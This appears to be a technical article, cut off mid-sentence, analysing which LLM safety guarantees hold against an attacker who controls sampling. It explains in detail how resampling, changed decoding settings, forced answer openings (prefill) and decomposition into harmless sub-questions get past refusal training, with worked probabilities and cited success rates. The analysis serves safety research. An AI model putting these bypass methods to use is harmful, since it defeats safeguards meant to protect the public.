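# Which AI safety properties survive an attacker who controls how text is sampled

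## How text is sampled and how much of it an attacker can control

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. It does not write anything by itself, and *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) calls neural language models "not inherently generative". A much simpler program called the sampler picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

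The distinction between the network and the sampler matters for safety because developers train the network, but whoever runs the software controls the sampler. A company that serves a chatbot keeps both on its own machines. But many models have open weights, meaning that the developer has published the network's parameters, and anyone who downloads them can write any sampler they like. They can discard an answer and sample another, or write the first words of an answer and have the network continue from there. Some of the protections that developers build into models depend on nobody doing this, though others may not.

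### From scores to text

Models work on tokens, which are short strings: a common word, part of a rarer one, a punctuation mark. A typical vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. For each token *i* the network computes a score *zᵢ*, the logit, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature *T* is a sampler setting that has no effect at *T* = 1. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero (ignoring rounding), because an exponential is always positive.

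An answer *y* to a request *x* comes out of many such steps, and its probability is the product of the probabilities at each step. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of sampling methods, start from the same factorisation:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Each factor depends on the request and on all the tokens before it.

To illustrate these settings with a toy example, suppose a user asks for something the model normally refuses, and the vocabulary has only four tokens. "Sorry" and "I", which begin refusals, have logits of 4 and 3, while "Here" and "Sure", which begin compliant answers, have logits of 1 and 0.

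| First token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 4 | 87.9% | 69.6% | 50.9% |
| I | 3 | 11.9% | 25.6% | 30.9% |
| Here | 1 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 11.4% |
| Sure | 0 | 0.03% | 1.3% | 6.9% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so here it produces "Sorry" every time. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities and draws among them. With *k* = 2, "Sorry" has 73% and "I" has 27%, and the compliant openings can't be drawn. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold *p*. At *T* = 1, a threshold of 0.9 keeps the same two tokens, and a threshold of 0.97 also keeps "Here". Temperatures near zero approach greedy decoding, and very high temperatures approach an even draw. In the table, raising *T* from 1 to 2 increases the chance of a compliant opening from just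 under 5% to about 18%. All of these methods act outside the network, so they don't change the four scores or their order.

The product also shows which step a refusal depends on. Suppose the network gives the full harmful content 60% of the time once an answer has begun with "Sure". The route through "Sure" then has a probability of 1.3% × 60%, or about 0.8%, and the model looks fairly safe mainly because it rarely begins with "Sure". A person who writes "Sure" at the start of the answer themselves raises the probability of the full harmful content to 60%.

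### Whose tokens they are

At every step, the network's input is the sequence of tokens so far, including markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The sequence doesn't record how each token got there. If the assistant's turn starts with "Sure", the sampler may have drawn that token with a probability of one in eighty, or an attacker may have typed it. The network receives the same input either way and returns the same probabilities for the next token. Networks store activations from earlier positions to avoid recomputing them, but these depend only on the tokens and the weights.

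Recent models can still infer from the text, to a degree, that something is off. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct its own answers to 20 prompts and four other models' answers to the same prompts. Its next-token predictions were markedly more confident on its own text. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, showed no such gap. G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal measure of how unlikely the latest token was under the model's previous predictions. When they asked the model outright whether someone else had written the start of its answer, it used a different mechanism, which compared the topic it had settled on while reading the prompt with the topic of the answer. By overwriting the stored activations for the prompt, they could make the model report an insertion where there was none.

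*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably models notice text inserted into their side of a conversation. The insertions argued against the model's usual choice on trivial questions, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged its own text. With the strongest prompting, it caught 95% of insertions into its reasoning. Detection depended partly on surface cues. Writing style mattered a good deal, and so did stray formatting tags that the testing software had left in one set of transcripts. When models were only told to continue the conversation, they almost never objected. When the inserted text was the start of the answer, Opus 4.5 flagged it but still went along with it in 28% of cases.

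G. and Lindsey suggest that the internal signal could become the basis of a defence against inserted text. It might, but the defence would rely on a guess that is sometimes wrong, and the attacker partly controls the cues behind that guess. An attacker who only redraws samples leaves no cue, because the model wrote every word.

### Levels of control

Attackers differ in how much of the sampling loop they control. The weakest form of control is resampling, which means sending the same prompt many times and keeping the preferred answer. If a single draw succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent draws succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. In the toy case, a compliant opening has a chance of under 5% per draw at *T* = 1, but a 91% chance of appearing at least once in 50 draws. Under greedy decoding, every draw is the same, so resampling doesn't help.

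An attacker who can only change the decoding settings seems to gain less than one might expect. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings and sampled 49 answers to each request under each setting. The share of single answers that counted as harmful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer among the 49 rose with temperature, *k* and *p*. A higher temperature made success less likely on many requests, but on others it raised the chance from practically zero to slightly above, which is enough for an attacker who samples repeatedly.

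Forcing the opening is a different sort of power. The attacker fixes the first *k* tokens of the answer, often under the name of a prefill, and the sampler takes over at token *k* + 1. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the step as

yₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

where the hats mark the attacker's tokens. The first *k* factors of the product no longer matter, and if the refusal lived there it has gone, which is why the attack works so well on current open-weight models.

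An attacker can do the same at any later point, by picking a token the model ranks low, or by letting the answer run until it turns into a refusal, deleting that sentence, writing another and resuming. A defender can also use the sampler to make refusals more likely. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that after a hostile prompt had made "Sure" the dominant first token for Vicuna-7B, words that begin a refusal were still among the top-ranked alternatives. Its defence has the sampler raise the probability of those words over the first few tokens. This is sensible for a company that runs its own sampler, but it gives no protection when the attacker runs it.

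Finally, an attacker may be able to read the probabilities. They can then see that "Sure" has a probability of 1.3%, try what follows it, and compare branches, so they can search for the output they want instead of relying on random draws. Full sampling control means having all of these powers at every position while the weights stay unchanged. Tampering goes beyond sampling control. It means changing the weights, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on new examples), or changing the internal activations, as G. and Lindsey did when they overwrote the stored prompt.

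| Power | Chat user | API customer | Holder of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing again | yes | yes | yes |
| Changing decoding settings | no | on some models | yes |
| Forcing the opening | no | on some models | yes |
| Choosing low-ranked tokens, editing midway | no | in part | yes |
| Reading the probabilities | no | the leading tokens, on some models | yes, all of them |
| Tampering | no | only where the provider offers fine-tuning | yes |

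The middle column covers customers whose own software calls a company's model over an application programming interface (API), and the controls they get vary by company and model. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists up to 128 answers per request, a temperature between 0 and 2, a top-p threshold and the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Customers can also add a bias to any token's logit, and extreme values effectively ban or force the token. Not every OpenAI model supports all of these settings, and support varies most among the newer reasoning models. Anthropic once recommended forced openings as a formatting aid, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a forced opening or a sampling parameter can make the request fail, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

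No such rules apply to someone who holds open weights. Companies that serve closed models can also screen requests and answers with separate filters. Struppek and colleagues point out that a person running a model locally can switch such filters off. Any remaining protection therefore has to be in the weights.

### What developers put in the weights

Refusal training is the usual safeguard. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until the tokens that begin a refusal have high probability right after such a request. This training changes the probabilities of the first tokens in a response more than those of later tokens.

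Representation-level defences work on the activations inside the network. For example, a developer may train the network so that the activation patterns associated with harmful content break down and it cannot produce a coherent answer. This is meant to protect against such content whenever it comes up, regardless of how the answer began.

Unlearning is further training of a finished model to remove chosen knowledge, such as certain laboratory methods in virology. If it works, the model may still comply with a request for that knowledge, but it will have no accurate information to give.

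Data filtering aims at the same result by leaving the chosen material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The drawback is that developers must decide what to exclude before training starts.

### Attack success rate

Researchers compare attacks and defences mostly by attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets an answer that a judge counts as harmful. The judge is usually another language model but may be a person. Two parts of this definition can change the rate even if the model under attack stays the same.

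The number of tries an attacker gets affects the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier comparison on a Llama 2 chat model, in which varying the decoding settings scored 89% and an attack that optimises a string of characters appended to the prompt scored 31%. The first method had 392 answers per request to choose from, and the second had one. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the two figures measure different things. Struppek and colleagues account for this by matching the number of tries. They test 23 kinds of forced opening in five variants each, and also send every request 115 times without a forced opening.

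The judge's errors are the other. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. For one answer per request, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe models and still make one look safer. Suppose both models give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If it flags 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones from the first model, the measured failure rate is 60%. If it flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones from the second, the measured rate is 46%. The distortion is worst for strong defences. At a true failure rate of 1%, a judge that flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones gives a measured rate of about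 11%, nearly all of it false alarms. Repeated sampling increases the chance of at least one false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a hundred, and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer still has a 98% chance of being flagged at least once in 392 draws.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack, and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. The test was hard because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the clear refusals that judges classify well. But an attack's measured success rate depends on how judges classify the doubtful answers that remained. A disproportionate part of the apparent success of Best-of-N, an attack that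 makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request, came from the judges' false positives.

Even the human labels in that study recorded whether the model complied, not whether its answer was accurate, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. That is a reasonable measure for refusal training, which aims to make the model decline. It can be badly misleading for unlearning and data filtering. A model that lacks the knowledge may follow a forced opening with fluent, confident nonsense, which the judge scores as a successful attack even though the attacker has learned nothing.

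## What a safety guarantee can mean when any token can be forced

The simplest safety guarantee would be that a model never produces a certain text, but no language model can meet it. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any finite text has some chance of following any prompt. This is true of both a carefully trained chatbot and a network with random weights. Top-k and top-p samplers rule out some tokens, but an attacker who runs the sampler can put them back, and can even force a token whose probability the computer has rounded down to zero.

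The chance of sampling a harmful answer can be extremely small. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats all possible answers to a prompt as a tree in which every branch is a token. The probability of a harmful answer is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful paths. There are too many paths to add up, but adding up the harmful paths in any part of the tree gives a lower bound on the true probability. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per test, ordinary sampling at *T* = 1 found nothing harmful from Phi-4 or Llama 3.2 3B. A search steered by the models' internal activations proved lower bounds of about 2 in 100 trillion for Phi-4 and 4 in 10 million for Llama, on one prompt each. These tests identified harmful answers using a list of three forbidden terms, so the results measure how often a term appears, not how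 often the model gives useful help with something harmful.

An attacker who forces every token has written the text themselves, and the model has contributed nothing. Ordinary users can come close to this without controlling the sampler, by asking a model to repeat a sentence word for word. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025) defines a model's control region as the set of outputs that a user can obtain with at least some probability β, and proves that the number of possible inputs limits its size. Probabilities add up to 1, so any one prompt can have at most 1/β such outputs. To be able to get any one of a million texts at least half the time, a user needs at least 500,000 different prompts, and picking the right prompt takes almost as much information as picking the text.

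A coherent guarantee therefore has to limit uplift, meaning what the attacker gains from the model beyond what they already knew or typed in. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measure uplift as a difference:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

For a set *T* of malicious tasks, r_attack is the share that a strong, safety-trained model completes accurately under attack. The baseline, r_weak, is the share that a weaker model without safeguards completes when asked directly.

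Many standard tests can't show much of such a difference, because weak models already do well on them. Brown and colleagues therefore built a set of 50 harder biology questions that strong models could answer, safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. GPT-5 refused nearly every question when asked directly, so it gave the right answer only 1.3% of the time. A weak model did little better than guessing on its own, but it reached 50.6% by breaking each question into harmless-looking parts, putting those to GPT-5 and combining the replies. Because the questions were chosen for weak models' failures, they will show more uplift than a typical task would. Still, the attacker made no openly harmful requests and had no control of the sampler.

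When an attacker can force tokens, the baseline for measuring uplift also has to include the text the attacker supplies. If the attacker forces the first half of a procedure and the model completes it, only the second half can count as uplift, and only if it is correct.

### What a forced opening saves

Resampling succeeds within *k* draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance of success on each draw, and it takes 1/p draws on average. This effort can be expressed in bits as log₂(1/p), so each additional bit doubles the expected number of draws.

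Suppose a model knows a dangerous fact and refuses to give it. An answer has a 0.00001 probability of opening compliantly, and half of the answers that open that way continue usefully. A single draw therefore succeeds with probability 0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.000005, so the attacker needs 200,000 draws on average, or 17.6 bits. The chance of success is 63% after 200,000 draws and reaches 95% after about 600,000. If the attacker forces the opening, each draw succeeds with probability 0.5. The attacker then needs two draws on average, or 1 bit, and five draws give a 97% chance of success.

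The attacker could supply the 16.6 bits in the forced opening without knowing anything about the subject, because everyone knows how a compliant answer begins.

A model may readily answer when asked for a random 30-bit fact it never learned, such as a code someone picked by tossing a coin 30 times. But each of the 2³⁰ possible values is equally likely to come out.

| | A fact the model knows but refuses to give | A random 30-bit fact the model never learned |
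|---|---|---|
| Expected draws by resampling | 200,000 (17.6 bits) | about 1.07 billion (30 bits) |
| Expected draws after forcing the opening | 2 (1 bit) | about 1.07 billion (30 bits) |

Controlling the sampler doesn't help the attacker here. Forcing the correct first ten bits of the code would leave only 20 to guess, but the attacker would need to know those ten bits already. Reading the probabilities doesn't help either, since they are all the same. Trying the values in order, without the model, would take half as many attempts on average as sampling from it.

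So the probability of a whole text is a poor measure of protection against an attacker who can force tokens. Researchers who study memorised training data use the same formula to calculate how many queries it would take to extract a given passage, an approach introduced in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024). For a sequence with a probability of 10⁻²¹, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) calculates that sampling would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries per second. Such a low probability is a barrier to resampling, but whether it is also a barrier to forcing tokens depends on where the improbable steps are. The attack may take little effort if most of them lie in a refusal that the attacker can skip, but if they lie in the content itself, the attacker has to know the content already.

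Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, met this distinction when they measured how likely Claude models were to give dangerous instructions. One of their measures was the probability of a whole harmful answer. Another was the probability of its most informative word, given the request and everything in the answer before that word. The second probability is higher, and they note that it describes an attacker who can prefill the answer. They also extend the resampling formula to attackers who vary the request. If request *i* succeeds with probability pᵢ, at least one of *n* requests succeeds with probability

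1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Models often give harmful answers at rates too low for a small test to detect. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, without any jailbreak. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. In 10,000 draws per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The judge may have flagged some harmless answers by mistake, and such errors accumulate over so many draws. However, Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge very rarely made this mistake with that model's refusals.

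### Recognising a right answer

An attacker can use the expected number of draws to estimate when a right answer has probably turned up, but not to identify which answer it is. Someone trying 30-bit codes on a lock learns immediately whether each one works. Without a lock to test them on, a billion candidate codes are no more useful than a list of every 30-bit number.

Most ways of checking lie somewhere in between. Suppose a check accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability *f*, the quantities that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses to analyse selection among many draws. Of the answers that pass, the share that is right is

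τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

The number of draws doesn't appear in this expression. More draws raise the chance that something passes, but not the chance that what passed is right. For the 30-bit code, even a check that always accepts the true value and wrongly accepts only one false value in a million will accept about 1,070 false codes for every true one.

Resampling recovers a refused answer much more easily than a missing fact. Nearly all the failed draws are refusals, which anyone can recognise, so the attacker needs expertise only to sort the compliant answers. Half of those are useful. If a check accepts 90% of the useful ones and 1% of the others, about 99% of what passes is useful. The attacker mainly needs the patience to keep resampling, whereas recovering a missing fact requires an almost perfect test.

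*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures how much a bad checker lowers accuracy on school mathematics problems. A small model answered each of 512 questions 32 times, and a single answer was right 20.9% of the time. A perfect checker picking from the 32 answers got 77.2% of the questions right. When the experimenters flipped 10% of the checker's verdicts, its score fell to 53.1%. With 30% flipped, it scored 28.7%, and with 50% flipped, it was useless. A checker that looked only at the format of the answer scored 21.3%, about the same as a single answer.

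Taking the most common of the 32 answers needed no checker and got 45.5% right. When a model knows something about the question, agreement between draws is evidence that an answer is right, because mistakes tend to vary more than right answers do. Agreement doesn't help with a random fact the model never learned, because every value is equally common. Right answers can also show signs of quality even when they are rare. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that more than 90% of the graded reasoning behind correct answers to mathematics problems was sound, even on problems the model seldom solved. A checker can look for such signs, though convincing but unsound reasoning may show them too.

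The same model can thus give different uplift to two attackers with identical control of the sampler, because one may be able to test its outputs more easily. Someone who wants malicious software can run each candidate program and see what it does. This test is imperfect, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) includes automated software tests among the checks that let wrong solutions through. Testing a candidate laboratory procedure may take weeks and require a working laboratory.

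### A likelihood threshold under a stated decoder

A precise guarantee has to make sense when the attacker types the harmful text, when the model knows the answer but refuses to give it, and when the model never learned it. The model can give the attacker uplift only in the second case.

One way to make "never" achievable is to replace it with "less often than a stated threshold". Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, do this with what they call the jailbreak oracle problem. The inputs are a model M, a prompt *x*, a decoder D (the sampler with fixed settings), a judge and a threshold. The question is whether there is any answer *r* that the judge counts as harmful and for which

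Pr_D(r | M, x) ≥ ε · L(n)

Here *n* is the length of the answer and L(n) is the average probability of the first *n* tokens of an ordinary answer. Lin and colleagues scale the threshold with length because every long text has a tiny probability, so almost any long answer would fall below a fixed threshold and pass.

BOA, a search program by Lin and colleagues, draws ten answers and then explores the tree of tokens for up to ten minutes per prompt, starting with the branches a judge rates most promising. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and default decoding, it found harmful answers to 24.2% of 128 prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 11.7% for plain sampling with the same number of tokens. One harmful answer is enough to disprove safety for a prompt, but a search that finds none is usually inconclusive. BOA ran out of time on 69.5% of the prompts and completed the search without finding a harmful answer on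 only about 6%. Lin and colleagues therefore describe it as a tool for falsifying safety claims, not verifying them.

Upper limits are also hard to establish by sampling. In Nazeri and colleagues' test of Phi-4, the 1,000-token budget allowed only about a dozen full answers. None was harmful, but that was still compatible with a true rate of harmful answers of up to 26%. Exact verification is also hard. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects results showing that certifying even simple properties of neural networks over all inputs is computationally intractable in the worst case. Those results do not rule out guarantees about special cases.

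The bigger difficulty is that an attacker with full sampling control chooses the decoder, and a guarantee for one decoder may offer little assurance under another. When Lin and colleagues switched Llama 3.1 8B from its default top-p sampling to top-k with *k* at 5, 10 or 20, BOA found harmful answers to over 90% of the prompts. Top-p sampling discards the alternatives when a refusal has nearly all the probability, whereas top-k keeps a fixed number of them, however unlikely they are.

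The definition doesn't work when an attacker can force tokens, whichever decoder is used to calculate the probability. Under the attacker's decoder, any text the attacker types in has a probability of 1, so every model fails. Under the developer's decoder, the model in the worked example might pass because its compliant opening has a probability of 0.00001, but an attacker who forces that opening would still get the answer in two draws.

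A smaller flaw is that the threshold applies to each answer separately. A million wordings of the same harmful answer, each with a probability of one in a hundred million, add up to a 1% chance of harm, even though each could be under the threshold. Nazeri and colleagues avoid this by adding up the probabilities of the harmful paths. With that fix, a likelihood threshold is a reasonable guarantee for a company to make if it runs its own sampler and limits the number of draws. The guarantee doesn't hold against people who download the weights.

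### Leakage beyond what the attacker already knew

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, start from the attacker's knowledge instead of the model's output. They distinguish two kinds of adversary. A security adversary succeeds if the model produces an output from a forbidden set. An inferential adversary succeeds to the extent that they learn the answer to a harmful question, whatever the outputs look like. For a question with one right answer, let *b* be the probability that the adversary gives to that answer before using the model and *a* the probability afterwards. The leakage is

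a · log(a / b)

With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 in the adversary's confidence in the right answer counts as a harm of about 2. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but counts as only 0.02, because the adversary still doesn't believe the right answer. Growing confidence in a wrong answer doesn't count as harm.

This measure handles all three situations correctly. Typing out a text doesn't change the attacker's beliefs, so nothing leaks. If the model never learned a random fact, its draws are unrelated to the true value, so nothing leaks however many draws the attacker takes. If the model has learned the fact and the attacker forces the opening, the draws skew toward the true value and the leakage is large.

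It also detects attacks that output judges miss. Glukhov and colleagues had a small model extract answers to hazardous biology questions from a larger one that had filters on its inputs and outputs. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, average leakage was 0.43 for a conventional jailbreak and 0.95 when the attacker broke the question into harmless parts. The second method also triggered the filters less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak.

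A guarantee then requires that expected leakage not exceed ε for any prior belief in a given set and any choice of *k* queries. If each query leaks at most ε, *k* queries can together leak *k*ε, plus a term for dependence between the answers. With a limit of 0.01 per query, the guarantee no longer rules out a rise in the attacker's confidence from 0.1 to 0.9 after 200 queries.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a mechanism that meets such a limit by returning the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise returning something harmless, such as an empty string. The probability *t* is the limit ε divided by the worst-case leakage of a single query, capped at 1. If the worst query leaks 2 and the limit is 0.02, the user gets one answer in a hundred on average. Honest users also lose 99% of their answers wherever the mechanism applies, and Glukhov and colleagues prove that every mechanism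 that limits leakage has some trade-off of this sort.

The definition of leakage still applies when an attacker fully controls sampling, but the mechanism fails because it sits between the model and the user, and anyone who runs the weights can leave it out. They can also make unlimited queries, so a per-query limit doesn't stop them unless it is zero. For open weights, the limit would have to cover everything anyone could learn from the network by any means.

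That is hard to measure in practice. In the experiments, the attacker was a language model, and its beliefs were the probabilities it gave to four multiple-choice answers. Nobody can read a person's prior beliefs that way, and many dangerous abilities, such as writing working software, are not beliefs in a single right answer. It is also unclear how to count saved labour. An ideal reasoner learns nothing from a conclusion it could have derived itself, but being given that conclusion might save a real attacker a year of work.

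### Closeness to a reference model

The last definition avoids questions about the attacker's mind by comparing the model with a reference model that had the same training, minus the dangerous material. The model is safe in this sense if it helps an attacker hardly any more than the reference model would.

A model's chance of revealing a secret has to be close to that of a reference model that never saw it, and this has to hold after every possible beginning, including those the model itself would almost never write. Suppose the secret has 200,000 equally likely values. The reference model guesses right once in 200,000 draws, and so does the refusing model in the worked example, so the two are equally likely to reveal the secret under resampling. After a forced opening, the refusing model is right half the time, while the reference is still right once in 200,000.

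Suppose that after any text, no next token is more than e^δ times as likely under the model as under the reference. Then an attack that forces any number of tokens and samples *n* others at a temperature of 1 is at most e^(δn) times as likely to succeed against the model as against the reference, because the forced tokens enter both calculations in the same way. For 1,000 sampled tokens, this factor is about 2.7 when δ = 0.001 and about 22,000 when δ = 0.01, so δ must be very small for the bound to be useful.

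Even then, the bound fails against an attacker who changes the temperature or reads the probabilities, because a slight preference for the correct token can be as useful to that attacker as a strong one. Suppose a secret consists of nine random digits, or almost 30 bits. At every position, the reference gives each digit a probability of 10%, while the model gives the true digit 10.09% and every other digit 9.99%. Ordinary draws from the model hit the secret only about 8% more often than draws from the reference, which is still roughly once in a billion. Greedy decoding, however, takes the top-ranked digit each time and prints the secret on the first attempt.

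*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* counts a text as extractably memorised only if it meets two conditions. Its probability must exceed a threshold set by a matched comparison, which is evidence that the model holds the text, and a fixed procedure must be able to reproduce it within a given number of queries. Much text meets the first condition but not the second. A developer who controls the sampler may find that acceptable, but if an attacker can force and rank tokens, the evidence that the model holds the text is the more worrying result.

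Leaving the material out of training meets the standard exactly, because the resulting model is the reference. Unlearning aims to match the reference, and tests such as leak@k compare repeated samples from the treated model with a retrained baseline. Differential privacy and near access-freeness formalize related ideas. The standard limits only what the excluded material adds, so none of these comparisons shows that the reference itself is harmless. A random code can't be deduced from other data, but a capable model might work out a laboratory method from ordinary textbooks, in which case a model identical to the reference would still be dangerous.

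### What the theorem about prompts implies for forced tokens

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that a behaviour which training has only made rare can come back in response to the right prompt. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) on some behaviour and looks at the expected score of the next sentence. It describes the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

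P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

The component P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. The theorem needs three assumptions. The weight α must be above zero. The expected score of P₋ must be at most some negative number γ after every prompt. And the two components must stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence drawn from P₋ is, on average, more probable under P₋ than under P₊ by a margin of more than β on a logarithmic scale (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Then for any ε > 0 there is a prompt of

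(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the model's expected score is below γ + ε.

The proof works by updating odds. After a text *s*, the odds that the model is continuing in the manner of P₋ are

α · P₋(s) / ((1 − α) · P₊(s))

Each sentence in the style of P₋ multiplies these odds by about e^β, so even a very small α is soon overcome. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If log(1/α) is 24, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, three sentences are enough. A defender who draws *n* answers and shows only the best-behaved one adds log(n)/β to the required length, which at β = 10 is less than one sentence for a thousand answers.

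The assumptions are stronger than they may look. Any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, but the worse part may not behave badly after every prompt or stay distinguishable from the better part. Full support doesn't ensure this either, since a network with random weights gives every harmful sentence a positive probability but has no harmful persona for a prompt to bring out. Wolf and colleagues could not isolate the components of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for P₋. Prompting the original chat model with sentences sampled from that copy made it behave badly within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted.

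Forced tokens update the odds just as prompt text does, because the formula doesn't depend on who wrote the text. If "Sure" is far more probable under a compliant component than under a refusing one, forcing "Sure" shifts the odds toward the compliant component. In the worked example, the compliant component has a weight of only about 0.00001, but the refusing one almost never starts with a compliant opening, so a few forced tokens are enough to make the compliant component the more likely of the two.

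The bound on length doesn't apply directly here. It guarantees that some prompt of a certain length exists when the attacker may choose all of the text, but it doesn't cover a particular forced opening. The conclusion also becomes meaningless if the attacker forces the answer itself, because anyone can bring the expected score of the next sentence down to −1 by typing a bad enough sentence.

Bad behaviour also does not imply knowledge. A prompt or a forced opening can move a model entirely to a component that tries to help with a crime but lacks the knowledge to do so. The 30-bit code shows why the theorem does not remove this limit. A model that never learned the code, but sticks to whatever value it has stated, is formally a mixture of 2³⁰ components, one for each value, and the component with the true value has a weight of 2⁻³⁰. A short prompt can bring out that component by stating the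 code, but an attacker who can write that prompt already knows the code.

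## Refusal under resampling and forced openings

Resampling and forced openings both get past a refusal by starting the answer differently. How well each attack works depends on how much training has lowered the probability of a compliant opening, and on whether training has also changed how the model continues after that opening.

### How refusal training changes the probabilities

Developers start from a base model, which has only learned to predict text and will often continue a harmful request with a harmful answer. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it harmful requests *x* together with refusals *r* and adjust the weights to reduce this loss:

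L = −Σₜ log p(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Every token of the refusal contributes a term to the loss, but these terms affect training very unequally. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, increasing that token's logit reduces the loss at a rate of 1 − *p*. Suppose the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1%. The rate for that word is 0.99. Four words later, the sentence is obviously a refusal and the base model gives the next word a probability of 95%, so the rate is 0.05, about a twentieth of the rate for the first word.

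*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves an idealised version of this. It assumes that, from some position onwards, the base model gives each next token of the answer a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of those later probabilities at the start of training is then smaller than C·√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the logits respond to the weights. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Real base models meet the assumption only loosely. On 256 harmful requests, the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the next token of a fixed answer rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The argument explains why training favours the opening, but probably not why training changes later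 tokens so little.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes this to the structure of the loss. Early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so the weights that shape them receive gradient from more terms of the loss. If that were the whole explanation, training on text about any subject would mostly change how the model predicts the beginning of the text.

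*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) instead attributes the weakness to the training data. People who write example refusals don't write ones that begin halfway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap, because it scores answers the model samples itself. Once the model begins nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it rarely samples a harmful opening, so training has little chance to penalise what would follow one. This explanation is the most useful for predicting attacks, because it identifies the middle of a harmful answer as text that training never covered.

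### A few tokens deep

Qi and colleagues called the result shallow safety alignment, and later work still builds on their measurements. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases in 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests. Such phrases alone could produce much of the effect of safety training. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% to 16.4% when forced to open with a refusal, depending on the phrase. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by making it likely to open with a refusal phrase and leaving the rest to ordinary text prediction.

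To find out whether real safety training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions at each position *k* of a harmful answer *y*. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions:

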